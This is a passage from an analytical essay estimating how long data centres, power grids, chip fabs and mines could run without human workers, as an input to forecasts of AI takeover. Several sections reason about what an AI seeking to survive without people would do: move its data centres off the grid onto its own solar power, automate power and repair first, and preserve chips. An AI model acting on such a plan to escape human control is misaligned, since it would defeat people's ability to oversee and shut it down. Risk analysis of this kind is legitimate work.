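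Most recent corrections have been toward faster progress. Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI progress, known as Bio Anchors, underestimated how fast effective computing power would grow, according to a review that Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. In January 2026, she expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, up from about five hours. In March, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

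These corrections all concern software and computing power. Lee erred in the opposite direction, about physical machines, when he expected delivery robots to spread quickly. Cotra and Lee may both have learned the right lesson from their mistakes, in which case AI research would be automated early and AI production late, with a much longer gap between them than Cotra expects.

Cotra and Lee largely agree about what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would like graphs of improvements in robot hands and of humanoid production. She would also want to know whether a great hand is impossible to build at present, even for $100 million, or merely unprofitable. If general-purpose robotics made no progress, she would push back her dates for the route that relies on robots. Lee would bring his dates forward if humanoids became cheaper, more capable and easier to repair faster than he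 expected. He would also do so if their numbers rose rapidly, even if they weren't very good.

Cotra and Lee would disagree about a fab that replaced 90 per cent of its staff with fixed machines. Cotra would count it as progress towards self-sufficient AI, because fewer people would be keeping the AIs running. Lee expects specialised machines to do most of the work in any case, so he would look at the remaining 10 per cent. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role.

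Cotra also wants a detailed map of what people and robots do at each step of AI production. Epoch AI has made something similar for research in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. A version for physical production could cover power stations, fabs and mines separately, and repeating it every year would show which was losing human jobs fastest.

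Such a map would become harder to read as the number of workers approached zero. Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work, people still do a few tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. Owners could find out by keeping everyone away from a working plant for several months and recording what stopped.

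## How much human work each system needs today

Microsoft has come close to running that test on a data centre. In 2018 it filled a steel cylinder with 864 servers and dry nitrogen, sealed it and sank it off Orkney, in Scotland. Nobody touched the servers until the company raised the cylinder two years later. They had failed at an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land. The engineers suspected that this was because nitrogen corrodes parts less than air does and because nobody was around to bump into things.

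The experiment used ordinary servers, which run much cooler than AI chips, and its electricity came from a grid that people maintained. It is therefore good evidence that a data centre can go a long time without repairs, but only while people maintain the power supply. Power stations, fabs and mines can also do part of their work unattended, though which part differs greatly between them.

### Data centres

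Software already handles most of the immediate trouble when an AI chip fails. In 2024 Meta reported that during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of the stops, and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72. Only three stops needed much manual work, and software restarted the job after the others. But software can't replace a dead chip, so a cluster maintained only by software would slowly lose working chips.

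Robots do a little of the physical work. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, describes robots that move heavy racks and take inventory at several Meta sites. The inventory robots struggle with corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras can't tell a green light from a red one. Workers still have to help the robots, and sometimes carry them from one building to another.

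Robotic repair is still at the trial stage. Since June 2025, Meta has tested two robots with two arms each on network cables at its campus in Altoona, Iowa. They work under supervision and more slowly than technicians. A single robot arm turns servers off and on again, and machines at a site in Ohio pull out components and push them back in, which often fixes a bad connection. One Meta worker thought a successful cable robot could eliminate up to 80 per cent of the work in some roles. However, Meta has acknowledged internally that robots aren't equipped for the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, the kind of rack in the newest AI data centres. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that the industry has had many pilots and demonstrations but no proven solution.

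People still install, route and replace most data-centre cables. According to *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026), which proposes a test for robots doing this work, the ports are tightly spaced and a robot has to insert connectors by touch without disturbing the ones next to them. Data centres also aim for more than 99.99 per cent availability, or less than an hour of downtime a year, so a robot that loosened one cable while fixing another would do more harm than good.

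Data-centre owners have good reason to keep trying to automate repairs. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* describes repairs that need many technicians and take anywhere from hours to days. If a rack cost $3 million and lasted four years, each idle day would waste about $2,000, probably several times a technician's daily pay. Microsoft is developing robots that clean the ends of optical fibres and handle cables and optical transceivers, the plug-in parts that turn electrical signals into light. It eventually wants robots to do everything from assembling the racks to taking them apart.

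Designers could also make the hardware easier for robots to repair, and in orbit they would have little choice. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes standard cartridges that dedicated machines could swap, and allows for 323 to 349 service operations a year for each megawatt. This is a planning figure for space hardware and a poor guide to how often parts fail on Earth, but it gives a rough idea of the workload. At that rate, the 60 gigawatts that Dean expects AI to use by the end of 2027 would need about 20 million operations a year. That would take 2,300 robots working without a break if each operation took an hour, or 55,000 if each took a full day.

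Both numbers are far smaller than the millions of robots in the takeover scenarios, and building 55,000 humanoids would take between three and four years at the 2025 rate. The deployment gap for data-centre upkeep could therefore be short once robots can do the work, so the capability gap is the larger obstacle.

New data centres are quick to build. They usually take two to three years, according to the IEA, but xAI got its first Memphis site running in 122 days, in an existing factory building. An abandoned data centre would fail within days if the grid went down, because backup generators typically have fuel for only one to three days. With steady power and cooling, it could run for years, though some of its chips would fail along the way. A leak in the cooling system might shut it down much sooner, especially if its racks were liquid-cooled.

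### Electric power

Many power stations already run with nobody in the building. Operators in a control room in Cooma run the hydroelectric stations of Australia's Snowy Mountains scheme. Solar farms need even less daily attention. Operators can often remotely start gas plants that run only when demand is high. But larger gas plants keep a few dozen staff, and a nuclear plant employs hundreds.

People still maintain the power system. Crews overhaul turbines, replace the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid, clear trees from power lines and rebuild the lines after storms. The work is spread over long distances, often outdoors and in bad weather. A robot that replaced a line crew would have to climb damaged poles on hillsides, which is harder than rolling along a flat floor between identical racks to make repairs in a data centre.

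People also restart the grid after it collapses. On 28 April 2025, a voltage surge disconnected one generator after another in Spain, and nearly all of Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Automatic protection had saved most of the equipment, and engineers restored the system piece by piece by the early hours of the next morning. They started with connections to France and Morocco and with hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power. Without them, the grid would presumably have stayed off.

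A grid without people would run until the first fault that its automatic systems couldn't contain. Nobody has tested how long that would be. Days or weeks seem more plausible than months for a large grid, since its operators constantly adjust for weather, demand and broken equipment.

Fuel sets a second limit. Gas plants keep little or no fuel on site, while coal plants in the United States usually have enough for two to four months, and a nuclear reactor runs for 18 to 24 months between refuellings. Solar and hydroelectric plants need no fuel, so an AI that wanted to survive by itself would do well to disconnect its data centres from the grid and power them with its own solar panels and batteries. The panels lose less than 1 per cent of their output a year. The inverters last perhaps 10 to 15 years, so the AI would have to keep spares.

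The connections in a power system take the longest to build. A solar farm can go up in about a year, but a new transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight, according to the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI*, which also found that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that average waits in the United States in the second quarter of 2025 were 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid. By the end of 2025, GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, had sold nearly all its production through 2028.

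These delays are partly due to queues, which more factories would shorten. But large transformers also take a lot of skilled labour, because workers wind the copper coils and stack the insulation by hand for each order. To get more electricity quickly, an AI would have to automate that work too, or keep the people who do it.

### Fabs

A modern fab moves its wafers with hardly any human help. Small vehicles carry them in sealed boxes along tracks under the ceiling, and software routes each box to its next machine. At Intel's site in Arizona, the tracks link several fabs, so a wafer can pass from one building to another without anyone carrying it. People shed dust, so chipmakers had a reason to automate wafer handling long before anyone talked about AI running factories.

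In chip fabs, the tools that deposit and etch thin films gradually coat their own insides, so technicians have to open them, replace worn parts, clean the chamber and check that the machine still gives the same results as before. When too many chips fail, engineers must work out which of a thousand or more steps caused it, often using know-how that nobody has written down. Equipment makers also send their own staff, and ASML alone employs thousands of people to install and service its machines at customers' fabs.

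TSMC expects its first three fabs in Arizona to employ about 6,000 people on an investment of $65 billion, or nearly $11 million per job. This high ratio supports Lee's guesses that machines already do most of the work and that a chipmaker would save little on wages by automating the rest.

Building a chip fab takes two to four years. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and started volume production there in the last quarter of 2024. Its fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes older types of chip, opened in February 2024, less than two years after work began. Volume production started there ten months later, in December.

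An unattended fab would probably make fewer chips within days and none within weeks, as one machine after another came due for cleaning. It would stop sooner if it lost power. In February 2021 a winter storm in Texas led the local utility to cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin. Although Samsung had some warning and staff on site to shut the machines down properly, the fab took more than a month to return to normal, and the company estimated the damage at about 71,000 wafers. An AI that lost control of the grid for a week could therefore lose its chip supply for much longer.

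### Mines and refineries

The best-known example of unattended heavy industry is iron mining in Western Australia. Rio Tinto runs more than 300 driverless trucks there, along with automated drills and driverless trains that take the ore to port. Staff at an operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, supervise them. China is also automating its mines. In May 2025, the power company Huaneng put a fleet of 100 driverless electric trucks to work in its Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia.

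These machines do production work at full scale every day, which no data-centre repair robot does. But conditions in a big open-pit mine suit them, because it is private land with few other road users and a truck repeats much the same trip between the digger and the crusher. People still load explosives into the drilled holes at most mines, operate many of the diggers, change tyres, and fix conveyors and crushers. Smaller and deeper mines, which supply many of the metals an AI economy needs, have much less automation, so the Pilbara isn't typical of mines in general.

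Refining is harder to leave unattended than digging. In December 2016 a power cut of about five hours hit an aluminium smelter in Portland, Australia. The molten metal began to freeze in its cells, and the plant took well over half a year to recover. Workers had to break out the solid metal and rebuild damaged cells before restarting them. A smelter can therefore fail within hours of losing grid power, even though the loss of mines would usually take longest to affect an AI.

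An interruption at a quartz mine has little effect on chipmaking for some time. Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine in September 2024 and stopped both producers of high-purity quartz there. They began to reopen about two weeks later, and chipmakers kept working from stocks throughout. This shows that the chip industry can cope with a short stop, but the effect of a stop of a year or more would depend on how much quartz and how many finished crucibles the industry holds. Companies don't publish those figures.

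Mining is the slowest of the four systems to build from scratch. S&P Global studied 127 mines and found that they opened an average of 15.7 years after the deposit was discovered. Exploration, studies, permits and financing took most of that time. Construction usually takes only two or three years, so an AI that already knew where to dig and needed nobody's permission might be able to open a mine in about the time it takes to build a fab. It would also have the mines that already exist.

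### The first system to fail isn't the most automated

The run-down times in the table are estimates for a system that people suddenly abandon. The estimates for power, fabs and mines are rougher than the others because nobody has tried abandoning those systems this way.

| | Runs without people today | What people still do | Time to build a new one | How long it would last alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
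| Data centres | Restarting jobs after a fault; moving racks at several Meta sites | Cabling, swapping parts, fixing leaks | 2–3 years; 4 months in an existing building | 1–3 days if the grid fails; years of slow decline if it doesn't |
| Electric power | Day-to-day running of solar farms, the Snowy hydro stations and some gas plants | Overhauls, line repair, restarting after a blackout | About 1 year for solar; 4–8 years for a transmission line | Days or weeks for a large grid; years for separate solar power with batteries |
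| Fabs | Moving wafers between machines, as at Intel's site in Arizona | Cleaning and repairing machines, finding the causes of faults | 2–4 years | Days or weeks |
| Mining and refining | Trucks, drills and trains at Rio Tinto's iron mines | Blasting, much of the digging, repairs | 16 years from discovery; 2–3 years of construction | Hours for a smelter without power; days or weeks for a mine |

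If all four systems had to run without people from tomorrow, the grid would probably cause the first serious failure, and the fabs and smelters would stop with it. Power stations need few people from hour to hour, but the grid also depends on people for repairs, which are scattered, varied and sometimes dangerous.

Parts of mining and chip fabrication are clearly more automated than data-centre repair. The largest mines routinely use driverless ore trucks and the newest fabs routinely move wafers by machine, while robots that swap network cables are still on trial. A planner who cared only about the AIs' survival would automate in the opposite order, starting with power and data-centre repair, because existing chips would keep working for years after the fabs stopped.

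This comparison is a little unfair, however, because it sets transport in one industry against repair in another. The four industries look more alike when compared task by task. In all of them, machines carry things, monitor gauges and follow schedules, while people fix what breaks. Rio Tinto's driverless trucks still need people to repair them, as do Meta's servers.

If repair is the last work left to people, data centres may well be the easiest place to automate it. The floors are flat, the light is good and there are thousands of identical racks. A technician often just swaps out the broken part and sends it away. A fab contains hundreds of kinds of machine, and a mine has uneven floors and poor light. Current levels of automation are therefore weak evidence about which system will be the first to run without workers. They mostly reflect where the work was repetitive and how much it cost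 to have people do it.

### What robots could do in late 2026

General-purpose robots have improved quickly in the past few months, and the best result from a working factory is for one simple job. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. At two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots used it to pick up loose metal brackets and put them in the right containers, while a second model kept track of the overall job. The robots succeeded 96 per cent of the time (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026).

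That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts it covers. Google hasn't disclosed the number of attempts, how long the task took, or how fast the line was moving, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The job also lacked some of the difficulties of repair, since the robot knew which parts to expect, worked in one place, and didn't have to find out what was wrong or force anything into a tight socket.

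With a 4 per cent failure rate at each step, a robot would finish only two in three ten-step repairs. To finish 99 in 100, it would have to cut that rate to 0.1 per cent, a fortieth as high. A robot can try again after a harmless mistake, such as dropping a bracket, but not after bending a pin or scratching a fibre. If attempts were independent, allowing one retry would raise its success rate at a step from 96 to 99.8 per cent.

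The same model did less well on other tasks. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that the model closed a toolbox lid in 93 per cent of attempts, took down a hanging cup in 75 per cent and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 per cent. The previous model scored 0, 29 and 0 per cent. Sweeping needs steady contact between a tool and a surface, as do many repairs, such as cleaning a fibre or scraping a chamber.

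Ordinary language models have also begun to control robots, though nobody designed them for it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised in five scenes and kept the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the same task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2.

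The average combines very different results across tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, doing sums on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor had brought, which resembles pushing a component back into a server. But across all the models, only five dishes were put in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry got into the washing machine. Sliding a plate between the prongs of a rack is somewhat like working among crowded cables, and cloth bends unpredictably, as cables do. The test also took place in simulation, where nothing wears out and mistakes do no damage.

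Real robots score lower but show the same rapid progress. In Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF, a two-armed robot tries 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time on average, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had managed before. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt 143 times in a row. Still, a failure rate of nearly 60 per cent is far too high for work on servers. 量子位 also notes that robot models generally do much worse on tasks that involve tools, soft objects or complicated contact; data-centre cabling involves at least two of these.

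Robots are improving so quickly that these numbers could be out of date within months. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks that have existed since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Performance on precision tasks also rose sharply, after a year without measurable progress. Playground calculates that, if the recent pace holds, within a year the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark, for about $12 each.

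Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and part of the jump came from the release of two unusually good language models. Even so, the results favour Cotra over Lee on one point. Robots with the same hands became much more capable when better AI controlled them, so the hands can't have been the main limit on these tasks. The results don't bear on Lee's worry about durability, because no test ran a robot for months and counted its repairs.

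Based on these results, robots in late 2026 could probably take over some simple data-centre jobs, such as pressing switches and reseating parts, with a person on call. An 80 per cent success rate, though high for a benchmark, is very low for a building that aims for 99.99 per cent. None of the tests covers anything close to rebuilding a turbine, re-stringing a power line or finding the cause of a fault in a fab.

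### How much of a cluster survives without new chips

If robots could keep a data centre and its power supply running but the fabs had stopped, the AIs would have to rely on their existing chips until the fabs restarted.

Meta's Llama 3 figures give a failure rate. Faulty chips and faulty chip memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 chips, so the rate per year was

(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9 per cent.

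If a share *f* of the working chips fails each year and nobody can make new ones, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *f*)^*t*.

This rate is probably too high, because Meta counted interruptions, and some of the chips that caused them may have worked again after a restart or minor repair. The table therefore also shows a rate of 3 per cent, which assumes that only a third of the interruptions involved a chip that had failed permanently.

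Whether anyone can swap parts matters just as much. A server usually holds eight H100s. The first and third columns assume that robots replace a dead chip with a good one from another server, so only dead chips are lost. The other two columns assume that no repairs are possible and that one dead chip disables its whole server, so the exponent is 8*t*.

| Years without new chips | 9% fail a year, with repairs | 9% fail a year, no repairs | 3% fail a year, with repairs | 3% fail a year, no repairs |
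|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 22% | 94% | 61% |
| 5 | 62% | 2% | 86% | 30% |
| 10 | 39% | 0.05% | 74% | 9% |

With repairs, the AIs would lose less than a fifth of their chips if self-running fabs came two years after self-running data centres, and less than two-fifths if they came five years after. Without repairs, most of the cluster could be gone within two years. For the first several years, a robot that can move chips between servers is therefore more useful than a fab. The no-repair columns are pessimistic, since engineers can sometimes set up a server to run on seven chips after one fails, but the columns also leave out failed fans, power supplies and network switches, which would go unrepaired too.

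The calculation assumes that the chips start new, that power and cooling never fail, and that the failure rate stays the same as the chips age. The last assumption is the weakest. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Titan supercomputer ran more than 18,000 Nvidia chips from 2012 to 2019. In about the fourth year, they began to fail much more often because of unforeseen corrosion in a tiny resistor on the circuit board, and the laboratory had to replace thousands of them. If AI Impacts is right that AI chips last five to seven years, the five-year figures are too high and very few chips would be left after ten.

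The AIs could also keep more chips working than the table shows by running them more gently than Meta did, and perhaps by sealing the servers in nitrogen. If nitrogen cut the 9 per cent annual failure rate by a factor of eight, as it did for Microsoft's undersea servers, 89 per cent of the chips would survive ten years. It isn't clear that the benefit would carry over to hot, liquid-cooled chips.

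Even heavy losses could leave a large population of AIs. Dean projects the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. At a 9 per cent failure rate with no repairs, about 2.3 million would still work after five years. Those chips could run 23 million AIs at ten copies per chip, the ratio behind Karnofsky's estimate. After ten years about 53,000 chips would remain, enough for half a million copies, if the surviving servers still had power and a network.
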